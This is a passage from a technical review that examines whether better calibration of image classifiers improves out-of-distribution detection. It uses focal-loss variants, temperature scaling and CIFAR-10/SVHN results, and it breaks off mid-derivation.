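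CIFAR-10-C avoids SVHN's problem with the softmax minimum because its labels remain valid, so a network can be calibrated on both the clean and the corrupted images. Calibration on both sets still doesn't determine the AUROC. Suppose, as in the previous section, that a classifier's accuracy is 96% on clean images and 70% on corrupted ones. Each row below describes an invented classifier that is perfectly calibrated on both sets. Low confidence counts as the sign of an OOD image.

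| Confidence on clean images | Confidence on corrupted images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 on all | 0.70 on all | 100% |
| Almost 1 on 95.6%, 0.1 on 4.4% | Almost 1 on 66.7%, 0.1 on 33.3% | 64% |
| 0.96 on all | 0.97 on 69%, 0.1 on 31% | 31% |

The classifier with an AUROC of 64% is the best at identifying its own mistakes, since nearly all of them have a confidence of 0.1. The one that scores 100% separates noisy images from clean ones, but its confidence doesn't show which noisy images it has mislabelled. The last classifier scores below chance because it is slightly more confident on most of the corrupted images than on the clean ones. Calibration fixes the average confidence on each set but not the ranking of individual images, which determines AUROC.

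### Calibration and refinement

Statisticians have long treated calibration and discrimination as separate qualities of a forecast. Their usual tool is a proper scoring rule, which scores probability forecasts so that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) cites 1968 work by Winkler and Murphy that already contained this idea. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome.

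Let *c* be a classifier's confidence in a prediction, let *y* be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *a*(*c*) be the accuracy of all predictions made at confidence *c*. The average Brier score then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(c-y)^2\bigr] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(c-a(c))^2\bigr]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[a(c)\,(1-a(c))\bigr]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

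Lower is better for both parts. The calibration part is zero when confidence matches accuracy at every level. The refinement part is small when confidence sorts predictions into groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. The steady classifier has a calibration part of 0 and a refinement part of 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. Another classifier has a confidence of 0.99 on 900 of 1,000 images and gets 891 of them right. On the other 100, it has a confidence of 0.59 and gets 59 right. It too is perfectly calibrated and 95% accurate, but its refinement part is only 0.033, because its confidence partly separates right predictions from wrong ones.

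*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) states that the Brier score's split holds for every strictly proper scoring rule, including the logarithmic score used in cross-entropy loss. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* credits this general result to Bröcker (2009). *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) extends the split to forecasts other than class probabilities and calls the second part sharpness.

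AUROC, like refinement, stays the same when the confidence values change but their order doesn't. Suppose every 0.99 in the last example becomes 0.80 and every 0.59 becomes 0.30. The predictions keep their order, so any AUROC based on them is unchanged. The refinement part is still 0.033, because the two groups contain the same images as before. Only the calibration part changes, from 0 to 0.041.

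Hebbalaguppe and colleagues measure refinement by AUROC, the probability that a correct prediction has higher confidence than an incorrect one. They warn that improving calibration can worsen refinement. For example, a tumour classifier might be right on 70% of its "malignant" predictions and 80% of its "benign" ones. Giving every "malignant" prediction a confidence of 0.7 and every "benign" one 0.8 produces good calibration, but real tumours and false alarms then have the same confidence. Earlier authors took the split of the Brier score into calibration and refinement to mean that one must be traded for the other. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues point out that this holds only when the total error is fixed, so a better classifier can improve on both.

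Refinement on CIFAR-10 measures how well confidence separates right from wrong predictions on familiar images, while the AUROC test measures how well it separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. A network could reliably give its mistakes on CIFAR-10 lower confidence than its correct predictions and still assign a confidence of 0.99 to every house number in SVHN. It is more natural to expect good refinement from a good OOD detector than a low ECE, but neither guarantees good OOD detection.

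### Calibration across several domains

The strongest theoretical case for calibration comes from a different setting, in which classifiers are trained on data from several sources, or domains, such as different hospitals. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) asks for calibration in each domain separately. Suppose a classifier gives some patients a 0.9 probability of illness, and 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. If each hospital had the same number of these patients, the classifier would look perfectly calibrated on the pooled data. The difference between hospitals suggests that the classifier relies on something whose connection to the illness varies, perhaps marks that technicians leave on X-rays. The paper calls this a spurious correlation.

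Requiring calibration in every domain discourages shortcuts whose accuracy varies between domains. If a classifier identifies digits by their colour, and colour matches the correct class 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in another, a confidence of 0.9 is right in the first domain and too high in the second. A classifier that uses the digit's shape, which is equally informative in both domains, can be calibrated in both.

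Wald and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. They assume that the features follow Gaussian distributions and that *d* of them are spurious. If a classifier is calibrated on more than 2*d* training domains that differ sufficiently from each other, it must give all the spurious features a weight of zero. It will then be calibrated on every new domain that fits these assumptions, even one in which the spurious correlations reverse. A similar theorem covers linear regression.

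Wald and colleagues also tested the idea on real data by fine-tuning the top layers of trained networks with a penalty for miscalibration in each training domain. For networks that detect tumours in tissue images, average accuracy at a hospital absent from training rose from 66.7% to 75.8%, although the original networks varied widely between runs. On satellite images, accuracy in the worst unseen region rose from 32.6% to 44.2%. Across 300 models they trained on coloured digits, average ECE over the training domains had a correlation of -0.92 with accuracy on data where the colours had switched. These results are good evidence that calibration can accompany robustness in the strict sense of keeping accuracy under shift.

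However, an ordinary ECE on CIFAR-10 doesn't meet the conditions. The linear theorem needs at least three domains even for a single spurious feature, and CIFAR-10 has only one domain. In one domain, the colour-reading classifier with a confidence of 0.9 has an ECE of zero. If colour matches the class only 10% of the time in new data, its accuracy drops to 10% while its confidence stays at 0.9. Wald and colleagues also assume that there are no hidden variables and that the domain doesn't directly alter the label. SVHN falls outside this framework because it has new classes. The theorems also assume unlimited data, and Wald and colleagues regard them more as motivation than as full justification for using the method on deep networks.

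The theorems also concern generalisation, whereas the AUROC test measures detection. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that an OOD detector can succeed by abstaining on unfamiliar inputs even if the underlying classifier has not learned to label them. A classifier can also generalise well but fail at detection, as with the perfectly robust classifier in the previous section, which would have an AUROC of only about 50% on CIFAR-10-C.

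Some other theoretical results require calibration on the new data itself, and that condition often fails. *ODP-Bench* (2025) examined a method that predicts a model's accuracy on unlabelled data from how often separately trained models agree. The method's original justification assumes that the models are calibrated as a group. Their calibration error was far higher on two shifted datasets, ImageNet-R and RxRx1, than on ordinary ImageNet images. The method still ranked models by accuracy very well, with rank correlations of 0.926 on ImageNet-R and 0.979 on RxRx1, where calibration was worse still. Its success evidently didn't depend on the calibration the theory assumed.

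### Confidence far from the training data

Some proofs point the other way. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative values and leave positive values unchanged. These networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the input space into regions and apply a fixed linear formula in each. If one input variable keeps growing, the input eventually enters a region it never leaves. There, each logit changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the largest logit and the rest can grow without limit, and confidence then approaches 1. Temperature scaling slows this growth but can't stop it, because it only divides the gap by a constant, *T*.

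Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024), in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*, cite proofs of this kind by Hein and colleagues (2019) and by Ulmer and Cinà (2021), which hold under certain conditions. They also observed the effect in practice. One of their networks, which had an ECE of only 1.81%, predicted from intensive-care records whether a patient would die in hospital. To create OOD inputs, they multiplied one variable in each record by a constant. The network became more confident as the records moved further from the training data, and the AUROC of maximum softmax probability fell from 47.9% with a constant of 10 to 30.6% with 100 and 13.2% with 1,000.

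Three things weaken this example as evidence against the link. Only about 7% of the patients died, so a low ECE is fairly easy to reach. A classifier that predicted survival for everyone at 93% confidence would have an ECE of almost zero. Multiplying a variable by 1,000 is also a much more extreme change than replacing a photograph with a house number, because pixel values have a fixed range. Finally, the design of the network matters. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues multiplied one variable in CIFAR-10 images by 10, the AUROC was 14.3% for a simple fully connected network but 88.0% for a 32-layer ResNet. The ResNet is much closer to the networks in the calibration papers.

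Azizmalayeri and colleagues infer that calibration on familiar data may not affect how confidence changes on unfamiliar data. They accept that better calibration might improve OOD detection for some network designs, but as far as they know, this "remains to be proven in general".

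## Training experiments: focal loss and its rivals

One way to test for a link is to train the same network design several times on CIFAR-10 and change only the loss, the quantity that training minimises. If calibration helps with unfamiliar images, the losses that lower ECE should also raise AUROC. Mukhoti and colleagues compared six losses this way in 2020, and two later papers added new variants of focal loss.

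### The six losses

In these definitions, *p* is the probability that the network gives to an image's correct class.

- Cross-entropy, the usual choice, is −ln *p*. For the cat picture with *p* = 0.68, it is 0.38.
- Brier loss adds up the squared differences between all ten probabilities and the ideal output, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For the cat picture it is 0.17.
- MMCE (maximum mean calibration error) is a smooth estimate of calibration error, added to cross-entropy as a penalty. ECE itself makes a poor training loss, because its bins give the network no smooth quantity to reduce.
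- Label smoothing keeps cross-entropy but softens the labels. With the 5% setting used here, the target is 0.95 for the correct class and about 0.006 for each of the other nine, so a probability of 1 is no longer ideal.
- Focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − *p*)<sup>γ</sup>, where γ is a number chosen before training. Mukhoti and colleagues tried 1, 2 and 3, and 3 did best on their validation images.
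- FLSD-53 is a sample-dependent focal loss. It sets γ to 5 for images whose correct class has a probability below 0.2, and to 3 for all others.

### How focal loss restrains confidence

Focal loss comes from object detection, where easy background regions far outnumber the objects and can dominate training. Its formula is:

$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\,\ln p$$

With γ = 0, focal loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 3, the cat picture's loss falls from 0.38 to 0.012, about a thirtieth. An image whose correct class has a probability of only 0.2 keeps about half of its loss, so the network's mistakes count for relatively more.

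The effect on training depends on the gradient, which determines how far each step moves the weights. Mukhoti and colleagues proved that, in the network's last layer, the focal gradient for an image is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by this factor:

$$g(p,\gamma) = (1-p)^{\gamma} - \gamma\,p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\ln p$$

For γ = 3 it takes these values:

| Probability of the correct class | Gradient relative to cross-entropy |
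|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.29 |
| 0.25 | 1.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.90 | 0.004 |

Focal loss therefore raises very low probabilities slightly faster than cross-entropy does, but barely raises them further once the network is fairly confident. The two γ settings in FLSD-53 come from this factor, which is close to 1 at *p* = 0.2 for γ = 5 and at *p* = 0.25 for γ = 3. A γ of about 7 or more is harmful because the gradient nearly vanishes at *p* = 0.5, so training stalls before the network becomes confident.

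Mukhoti and colleagues tracked the effect while training ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, for 350 epochs, or passes through the training images. With cross-entropy, the test loss began to rise after epoch 150, entirely because the network was becoming more confident about test images it got wrong. ECE rose at the same time. With focal loss, this rise was much smaller. The last layer's weights started out larger under focal loss than under cross-entropy, but the order reversed between epochs 150 and 250, as expected from the gradient factor.

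They also give a second explanation, based on entropy. For γ of at least 1, (1 − *p*)<sup>γ</sup> is never smaller than 1 − γ*p*, so:

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\ln p \;\ge\; -\ln p \;-\; \gamma\,(-p\ln p)$$

The right-hand side is cross-entropy minus γ times the correct class's contribution to the softmax entropy. Minimising it would mean fitting the label while keeping some entropy, and for γ = 3 its lowest point is at a probability of about 0.63. But it is only a bound, and focal loss itself is still lowest at *p* = 1 when each image has a single certain label, as Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge. The gradient argument seems to explain more directly why confidence stays lower in practice.

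Focal loss can also overcorrect. It isn't a proper scoring rule, so when the label is uncertain, the prediction that minimizes expected loss differs from the true probability. Suppose there are two classes, and 90% of images that look like a given picture are cats. With γ = 3, expected focal loss is lowest when the network assigns "cat" a probability of about 65%. On CIFAR-10, where cross-entropy makes networks overconfident, lowering confidence in this way improves calibration, but on other data it may not.

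Mukhoti and colleagues tested focal loss on OOD images because it regularises the network during training, meaning that it limits how closely the network fits the training data. They thought this might lead the network to learn features that hold up better on OOD data. They contrasted focal loss with temperature scaling, which earlier work had found to help less when the data shifts.

One of their small experiments shows why the gain isn't automatic. They trained a model with only two weights to separate two groups of points, after flipping 10% of the labels. Cross-entropy and focal loss gave weights that pointed in the same direction, so the two models made the same predictions. But the cross-entropy weights were much larger, and almost all of that model's mistakes had a confidence above 90%. In a two-class model like this, shrinking the weights lowers confidence without changing the ranking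 of inputs by confidence, so AUROC would be the same for both losses. Focal loss can improve detection in such a model only by changing the direction of the weights. In a deep network, the corresponding change would be in the features it learns.

### The 2020 results

Mukhoti and colleagues measured AUROC for the 110-layer ResNet-110 and for Wide-ResNet-26-10, which has 26 much wider layers. They trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and kept 5,000 for validation. The CIFAR-10-C column covers only the heaviest Gaussian noise. All figures are percentages measured before temperature scaling.

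| Network | Loss | ECE | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | Cross-entropy | 4.41 | 61.71 | 77.53 |
| ResNet-110 | Brier | 2.56 | 94.80 | 84.09 |
| ResNet-110 | MMCE | 5.08 | 85.31 | 71.96 |
| ResNet-110 | Label smoothing | 2.09 | 68.68 | 72.17 |
| ResNet-110 | Focal (γ = 3) | 1.55 | 96.74 | 82.27 |
| ResNet-110 | FLSD-53 | 1.87 | 90.83 | 85.05 |
| Wide-ResNet | Cross-entropy | 3.23 | 96.82 | 81.06 |
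| Wide-ResNet | Brier | 1.25 | 94.51 | 85.03 |
| Wide-ResNet | MMCE | 3.29 | 97.35 | 82.17 |
| Wide-ResNet | Label smoothing | 4.26 | 84.63 | 71.10 |
| Wide-ResNet | Focal (γ = 3) | 1.69 | 98.19 | 82.17 |
| Wide-ResNet | FLSD-53 | 1.56 | 98.29 | 87.05 |

One of the two focal losses has the highest AUROC in all four comparisons, and both are well calibrated on both networks. Accuracy can't explain much of their advantage, because the six losses differ by only 0.6 points in classification error on ResNet-110 and 0.3 on Wide-ResNet. On ResNet-110, replacing cross-entropy with focal loss cuts ECE by almost two-thirds and raises AUROC on SVHN by 35 points.

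The other losses fit the pattern less well. Label smoothing halves ECE on ResNet-110 but gains only 7 points on SVHN and loses 5 on CIFAR-10-C. MMCE, the one loss built directly around calibration error, makes calibration slightly worse, yet its SVHN score is 24 points above that of cross-entropy. On Wide-ResNet, Brier loss has the lowest ECE and the second-lowest SVHN score, but cross-entropy already reaches 96.82% on SVHN with this network, which leaves the better-calibrated losses little room to improve.

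A Kendall correlation can summarise the whole table. For each of the 15 pairs of losses, we ask whether the better-calibrated one also has the higher AUROC. The correlation is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by 15. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Mukhoti and colleagues don't report one, but these values can be calculated from their published tables:

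| Network | SVHN | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Wide-ResNet | 0.33 | 0.67 |

All four correlations are positive, as expected if the claim is true. But with only six losses, a correlation is significant at the 5% level only if calibration and detection rank at most one pair of losses differently, and here they rank two to five pairs differently. Correlations this large would not be unusual even if calibration and detection were unrelated. The four values also aren't independent, because the same networks appear in both the SVHN and CIFAR-10-C columns.

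The results also depend on how calibration is measured. When the bins hold equal numbers of predictions, the calibration error of label smoothing on ResNet-110 rises from 2.09% to 4.44%, slightly worse than that of cross-entropy. Its low ECE in the table was partly an effect of the binning. With this measure, the correlations become 0.47 and 0.47 for SVHN, and 0.73 and 0.80 for CIFAR-10-C. The correlation of 0.80 would pass the 5% test on its own, but it is one of eight from the same twelve networks. Calibration seems to track the detection of heavy noise more closely than the detection of house numbers, at least on these two designs.

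### A claim softened in review

Mukhoti and colleagues added the AUROC table after first submitting their paper to NeurIPS. The original submission claimed that focal loss made networks "significantly more robust to out-of-distribution samples" and supported this with entropy histograms. Two of the four reviewers asked for AUROC. One also warned that testing on SVHN alone was not enough, because detection results vary widely between OOD datasets.

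The same reviewer wanted evidence that networks stay calibrated on CIFAR-10-C. Mukhoti and colleagues responded with scores for detecting CIFAR-10-C, and the reviewer pointed out that detection is a different question from calibration. When recommending acceptance, the conference asked them to clarify their wording about OOD data. The published introduction makes the narrower claim that focal loss is better at detecting OOD samples, but the experiments section still contains the wording about robustness.

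Some later work tests OOD detection and robustness to corruption separately. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) uses AUROC only for SVHN, with maximum softmax probability as the score. For CIFAR-10-C, it measures robustness across all 15 corruption types and five severities.

### AdaFocal and the failed reproduction

Ghosh, Schaaf and Gormley (2022), in *AdaFocal*, started by observing that no single γ suits every prediction. They sorted a ResNet-50's predictions into 15 bins by confidence. In the lowest bin, γ = 3 left the network overconfident. Higher values worked better there but made the network underconfident in the middle bin.

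AdaFocal therefore gives each bin its own γ and adjusts it during training. After each epoch, it compares the mean confidence *C* in a bin of validation images with the accuracy *A*, and updates γ as follows:

$$\gamma_{\text{new}} = \gamma_{\text{old}}\; e^{\,C-A}$$

If a bin has a mean confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 80%, its γ rises by about 11%, which restrains confidence further. If the network is underconfident in that bin, γ falls. Once γ drops below 0.2, the method switches to inverse focal loss, −(1 + *p*)<sup>|γ|</sup> ln *p*, which raises confidence by giving extra weight to images the network is already confident about. The method caps γ at 20.

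AdaFocal's calibration error, averaged over five runs with equal-sized bins, was 0.71% on ResNet-110 and 0.64% on Wide-ResNet, compared with 4.39% and 3.42% for cross-entropy. It also avoids the overcorrection that a fixed focal loss can cause. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy had an error of 2.93%. FLSD-53 made the network underconfident and raised the error to 16.77%, while AdaFocal lowered it to 1.87%.

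For OOD detection, Ghosh and colleagues followed the 2020 test and built on the code that Mukhoti and colleagues released. They report that they could not reproduce the SVHN score of 96.74% for focal loss on ResNet-110 and got 90.27% instead. Most of their other focal loss scores are lower too, but they comment only on that one. The table compares the two papers' AUROCs.

| Network | Loss | SVHN, 2020 | SVHN, 2022 | CIFAR-10-C, 2020 | CIFAR-10-C, 2022 |
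|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | Focal (γ = 3) | 96.74 | 90.27 | 82.27 | 80.11 |
| ResNet-110 | FLSD-53 | 90.83 | 90.33 | 85.05 | 82.06 |
| ResNet-110 | AdaFocal | – | 96.09 | – | 84.96 |
| Wide-ResNet | Focal (γ = 3) | 98.19 | 90.92 | 82.17 | 83.33 |
| Wide-ResNet | FLSD-53 | 98.29 | 93.08 | 87.05 | 80.00 |
| Wide-ResNet | AdaFocal | – | 96.63 | – | 89.52 |

The Wide-ResNet results matter most for the claim. In the original table, both focal losses beat cross-entropy on SVHN. With the 2022 scores, both fall below cross-entropy's 96.82%, by 5.9 points for plain focal loss and 3.7 for FLSD-53. Their original advantage was less than 1.5 points, much smaller than the difference between the two papers' results for the same loss and network.

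FLSD-53's calibration on Wide-ResNet changed far less between the papers. With equal-sized bins, its calibration error was 1.52% in 2020 and averaged 1.82% in 2022, both well below the error for cross-entropy. The SVHN score still dropped by 5 points. Evidently, models with the same design and loss can have similar calibration but quite different detection scores.

The 2022 scores for cross-entropy, Brier loss, MMCE and label smoothing match the 2020 table to the last digit. Separate training runs would almost certainly differ by at least a few hundredths of a point, so Ghosh and colleagues probably copied the figures or tested the trained networks that Mukhoti and colleagues offer for download. If so, the reuse is reasonable, but the 2022 paper provides no new evidence about how well cross-entropy detects unfamiliar images, and it compares new focal networks with old baselines.

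Ghosh and colleagues conclude that AdaFocal greatly improves detection, and in their own table it beats both earlier focal losses in all four comparisons. On SVHN, though, it scores below the best focal loss result in the 2020 table on both networks. Its 96.63% on SVHN with Wide-ResNet is also slightly below cross-entropy's 96.82% and MMCE's 97.35%, although both have about five times AdaFocal's calibration error. The CIFAR-10-C result supports the claim better, since AdaFocal's 89.52% is the highest Wide-ResNet score in either paper.

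### Dual focal loss

Tao, Dong and Xu (2023) also wanted to correct focal loss's underconfidence, but they did it by changing the formula. Ordinary focal loss depends only on the correct class's probability. Dual focal loss also uses *p<sub>j</sub>*, the largest of the probabilities that are lower than the correct class's:

$$L_{\text{dual}} = -(1-p+p_j)^{\gamma}\,\ln p$$

For the cat picture, the runner-up is dog at 0.25, so the multiplier is 0.57<sup>γ</sup>. If the same leftover probability were spread evenly over the nine other classes, *p<sub>j</sub>* would be about 0.035 and the multiplier 0.35<sup>γ</sup>. Ordinary focal loss penalises the two cases equally, but dual focal loss with γ = 5 penalises the first about eleven times as heavily as the second, which encourages the network to widen the gap between the cat and dog probabilities.

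The loss again calibrated well on CIFAR-10, lowering a ResNet-50's ECE to 0.46%, though this depended on γ. With γ = 3, the same network had an ECE of 1.79%. Tao and colleagues measured AUROC on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, whose layers receive the outputs of many earlier ones. They also tested inverse focal loss as a separate method. They label cross-entropy "weight decay" and FLSD-53 "focal loss".

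| Network | Loss | ECE | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 4.35 | 94.32 | 86.23 |
| ResNet-50 | Brier | 1.82 | 93.59 | 90.21 |
| ResNet-50 | MMCE | 4.56 | 85.17 | 89.97 |
| ResNet-50 | Label smoothing | 2.96 | 78.88 | 72.01 |
| ResNet-50 | Inverse focal | 4.41 | 92.41 | 77.81 |
| ResNet-50 | FLSD-53 | 1.55 | 92.48 | 89.45 |
| ResNet-50 | Dual focal | 0.46 | 94.34 | 87.93 |
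| DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 4.52 | 84.43 | 87.61 |
| DenseNet-121 | Brier | 1.53 | 94.65 | 87.38 |
| DenseNet-121 | MMCE | 5.10 | 85.88 | 84.90 |
| DenseNet-121 | Label smoothing | 1.88 | 78.79 | 73.67 |
| DenseNet-121 | Inverse focal | 4.61 | 74.08 | 76.72 |
| DenseNet-121 | FLSD-53 | 1.22 | 89.59 | 89.47 |
| DenseNet-121 | Dual focal | 0.57 | 93.78 | 89.56 |

On ResNet-50, dual focal loss cuts ECE to about a tenth of cross-entropy's, but its AUROC on SVHN is practically the same (94.34%, against 94.32% for cross-entropy). On CIFAR-10-C, its AUROC is 1.7 points higher than cross-entropy's but lower than that of Brier loss, FLSD-53 and even MMCE, whose ECE is ten times higher than dual focal loss's.

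The results are much more favourable with DenseNet-121. Dual focal loss raises the SVHN score by more than 9 points and has the best score on CIFAR-10-C. Brier loss does slightly better on SVHN, but its ECE is nearly three times that of dual focal loss.

Across the seven losses, the Kendall correlations between calibration and detection, calculated from these figures, are 0.43 on SVHN for both networks. On CIFAR-10-C, they are 0.05 for ResNet-50 and 0.52 for DenseNet-121. None is significant at the 5% level, and the near-zero value for ResNet-50 counts against the idea that better-calibrated networks reliably detect noise better. Label smoothing lowers several of the correlations because it calibrates fairly well but detects poorly on both networks.

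### Which networks gain

The four network designs have different starting points. For each design, the table counts the losses that had a lower ECE than cross-entropy, and how many of those losses also had a higher AUROC on SVHN. It includes AdaFocal and dual focal loss where the papers tested them and uses the 2022 scores for the focal losses on ResNet-110 and Wide-ResNet.

| Network | Cross-entropy ECE | Cross-entropy AUROC, SVHN | Better-calibrated losses | Of these, higher AUROC |
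|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 4.41 | 61.71 | 5 | 5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 4.52 | 84.43 | 4 | 3 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.35 | 94.32 | 4 | 1 |
| Wide-ResNet | 3.23 | 96.82 | 4 | 0 |

Better-calibrated losses improved detection of SVHN images where cross-entropy did poorly, but helped little or not at all where it did well. The only success on ResNet-50 was dual focal loss, which led by 0.02 points. With the 2020 focal scores, the last row would be 2 of 4, and the pattern would be weaker but still visible.

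The first three rows also show that ECE is a poor predictor of detection across network designs. The cross-entropy networks have nearly identical ECEs, between 4.35% and 4.52%, but their SVHN scores range from 61.71% to 94.32%. Something other than calibration produces this gap of almost 33 points, which is larger than nearly all the gains that these papers attribute to a better loss.

ResNet-110's score of 61.71% with cross-entropy could reflect a weakness of that loss on this architecture that the other losses fix, or just an unlucky run, after which almost any second run would look like an improvement. Every other loss did score higher, including MMCE, which gave worse calibration. Scores varied far too little across Tian and colleagues' five runs to explain a 30-point gap, but that may not hold for a 110-layer network. A few more cross-entropy runs would show which explanation is right,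 but the 2022 paper only repeats the old score.

The pattern is more even on CIFAR-10-C, where 12 of the same 17 better-calibrated networks scored higher than cross-entropy. Three of the five exceptions used label smoothing. This is the best support for the claim in the three papers, but it concerns only noise detection. None of the papers gives accuracy or ECE on the noisy images, which would show whether the extra uncertainty was justified.

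### Single runs

Ghosh and colleagues averaged calibration error over five runs. Tao and colleagues repeated the ResNet-50 calibration experiment and reported an ECE of 0.49% (standard error 0.05) for dual focal loss and 4.4% (standard error 0.15) for cross-entropy. A difference that large is plainly real. The AUROC tables in all three papers, however, have one figure for each network and no measure of spread.

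Tao and colleagues set every random seed to 1, which makes the experiments easier to repeat exactly but doesn't show how much the results vary between seeds. They also reused some trained networks from the 2020 release. Their ECEs for cross-entropy, Brier loss, MMCE, label smoothing and FLSD-53 on both designs are the same as Mukhoti and colleagues' original figures, so the three papers contain fewer separate experiments than it appears from their tables.

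The failed reproduction gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. Across the four SVHN comparisons, the focal scores differed between the papers by 0.5, 5.2, 6.5 and 7.3 points. Differences in software or settings may have contributed, as well as random seeds. Small leads in these tables therefore mean little. The gains of about 30 points on ResNet-110 and 9 on DenseNet-121 are harder to dismiss, although each depends on a single cross-entropy network.

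### Calibration or the loss itself

Like the mixup experiments, these would have trouble isolating calibration as the cause, even with many runs. Changing the loss affects how confident the network becomes, but also which images influence training, how large the weights grow and which features the network learns. Focal loss might improve calibration and, separately, teach the network features that distinguish house numbers from animals and vehicles.

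In some comparisons, changing the loss changes detection without improving calibration. On DenseNet-121, inverse focal loss has almost the same ECE as cross-entropy (4.61% against 4.52%), but its AUROC on SVHN is 10 points lower. On ResNet-110, MMCE gains 24 points even though its ECE is higher. Each comparison relies on single runs, but together they make it hard to argue that ECE drives the AUROC.

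Mukhoti and colleagues trained ResNet-110 with γ set to 1, 2 and 3, and ECE fell from 3.46% to 2.70% to 1.55%, but they published AUROC only for γ = 3. AUROC scores for the other two values would show whether detection improves with calibration as γ increases. A steady rise over several seeds would be much better evidence than a comparison of six unrelated losses, though γ also affects the features. Holding the features fixed requires changing a network's calibration after training.

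## Rescaling experiments: changing calibration without retraining

Temperature scaling changes a trained network's calibration by dividing its logits by a single number, *T*. The weights, features and predicted classes stay the same. If better calibration itself improved OOD detection, AUROC should rise as ECE falls.

Mukhoti and colleagues ran this test alongside their comparison of losses. For each network, they tried temperatures up to 10 in steps of 0.1 and kept the one with the lowest ECE on their validation images. They found that minimising ECE directly gave stronger baselines than the more common procedure, which fits the probabilities to the labels. It also suits the question here, because lower ECE is what is supposed to help. They then recomputed the softmax entropies and measured AUROC again.

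### Scores after scaling

The table gives the scores after scaling, in percent, with the change from the unscaled network in brackets.

| Network | Loss | *T* | ECE | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | Cross-entropy | 2.8 | 1.09 (−3.32) | 59.66 (−2.05) | 75.16 (−2.37) |
| ResNet-110 | Brier | 1.2 | 1.25 (−1.31) | 95.13 (+0.33) | 83.86 (−0.23) |
| ResNet-110 | MMCE | 2.8 | 1.42 (−3.66) | 85.39 (+0.08) | 70.02 (−1.94) |
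| ResNet-110 | Label smoothing | 1.0 | 2.09 (0) | 68.68 (0) | 72.18 (+0.01) |
| ResNet-110 | Focal (γ = 3) | 1.1 | 1.02 (−0.53) | 96.92 (+0.18) | 82.18 (−0.09) |
| ResNet-110 | FLSD-53 | 1.1 | 1.07 (−0.80) | 90.97 (+0.14) | 84.70 (−0.35) |
| Wide-ResNet | Cross-entropy | 2.2 | 0.92 (−2.31) | 97.62 (+0.80) | 80.68 (−0.38) |
| Wide-ResNet | Brier | 1.0 | 1.25 (0) | 94.51 (0) | 85.03 (0) |
| Wide-ResNet | MMCE | 2.2 | 0.86 (−2.43) | 97.95 (+0.60) | 81.72 (−0.45) |
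| Wide-ResNet | Label smoothing | 0.8 | 1.84 (−2.42) | 84.66 (+0.03) | 71.16 (+0.06) |
| Wide-ResNet | Focal (γ = 3) | 0.9 | 0.97 (−0.72) | 98.05 (−0.14) | 81.86 (−0.31) |
| Wide-ResNet | FLSD-53 | 0.9 | 0.84 (−0.72) | 98.20 (−0.09) | 87.30 (+0.25) |

ResNet-110 with cross-entropy had the most room for improvement in calibration. Scaling cut its ECE from 4.41% to 1.09%, but its AUROC on SVHN fell from 61.71% to 59.66%. None of the 24 AUROC scores changed by more than 2.4 points.

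Two of the twelve networks had a best temperature of 1, so scaling did not change them. For the other ten, ECE always fell, while AUROC rose in 9 comparisons and fell in 11. The four networks with temperatures above 2 had the largest calibration gains, but they lost an average of 0.7 points of AUROC.

Scaling also allows a fairer comparison between losses, because it brings their ECEs close together. On ResNet-110, cross-entropy and FLSD-53 have nearly equal ECEs after scaling, 1.09% and 1.07%, but their AUROCs on SVHN are 59.66% and 90.97%. The AUROC gap was 29 points before scaling and 31 after, so a lower ECE doesn't explain why the focal-loss network is better at detecting SVHN images.

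The Kendall correlations from the previous section can be recalculated with the scaled networks. A third row ranks the losses by test cross-entropy after scaling instead of by ECE. Mukhoti and colleagues also report this cross-entropy.

| Ranking of the six losses | ResNet-110, SVHN | ResNet-110, CIFAR-10-C | Wide-ResNet, SVHN | Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE before scaling | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
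| ECE after scaling | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Test cross-entropy after scaling | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

On Wide-ResNet, one correlation doubled and the other halved, although every AUROC in those columns changed by less than a point. The scaled ECEs are so close together that their order is partly due to chance, and correlations over six losses are unstable.

Test cross-entropy does at least as well as scaled ECE in every column. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so it measures both calibration and refinement, and after scaling removes most of the calibration error, it mostly measures refinement. This result fits the theoretical argument that refinement is more closely related to OOD detection than calibration is, but it is weak evidence because none of these correlations is significant at the 5% level.

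### Why AUROC barely moves

AUROC depends only on how the images rank by uncertainty, and dividing all the logits by the same number does little to that ranking. With two classes, it does nothing at all. Let *d* be the gap between the two logits. The network's confidence is then:

$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

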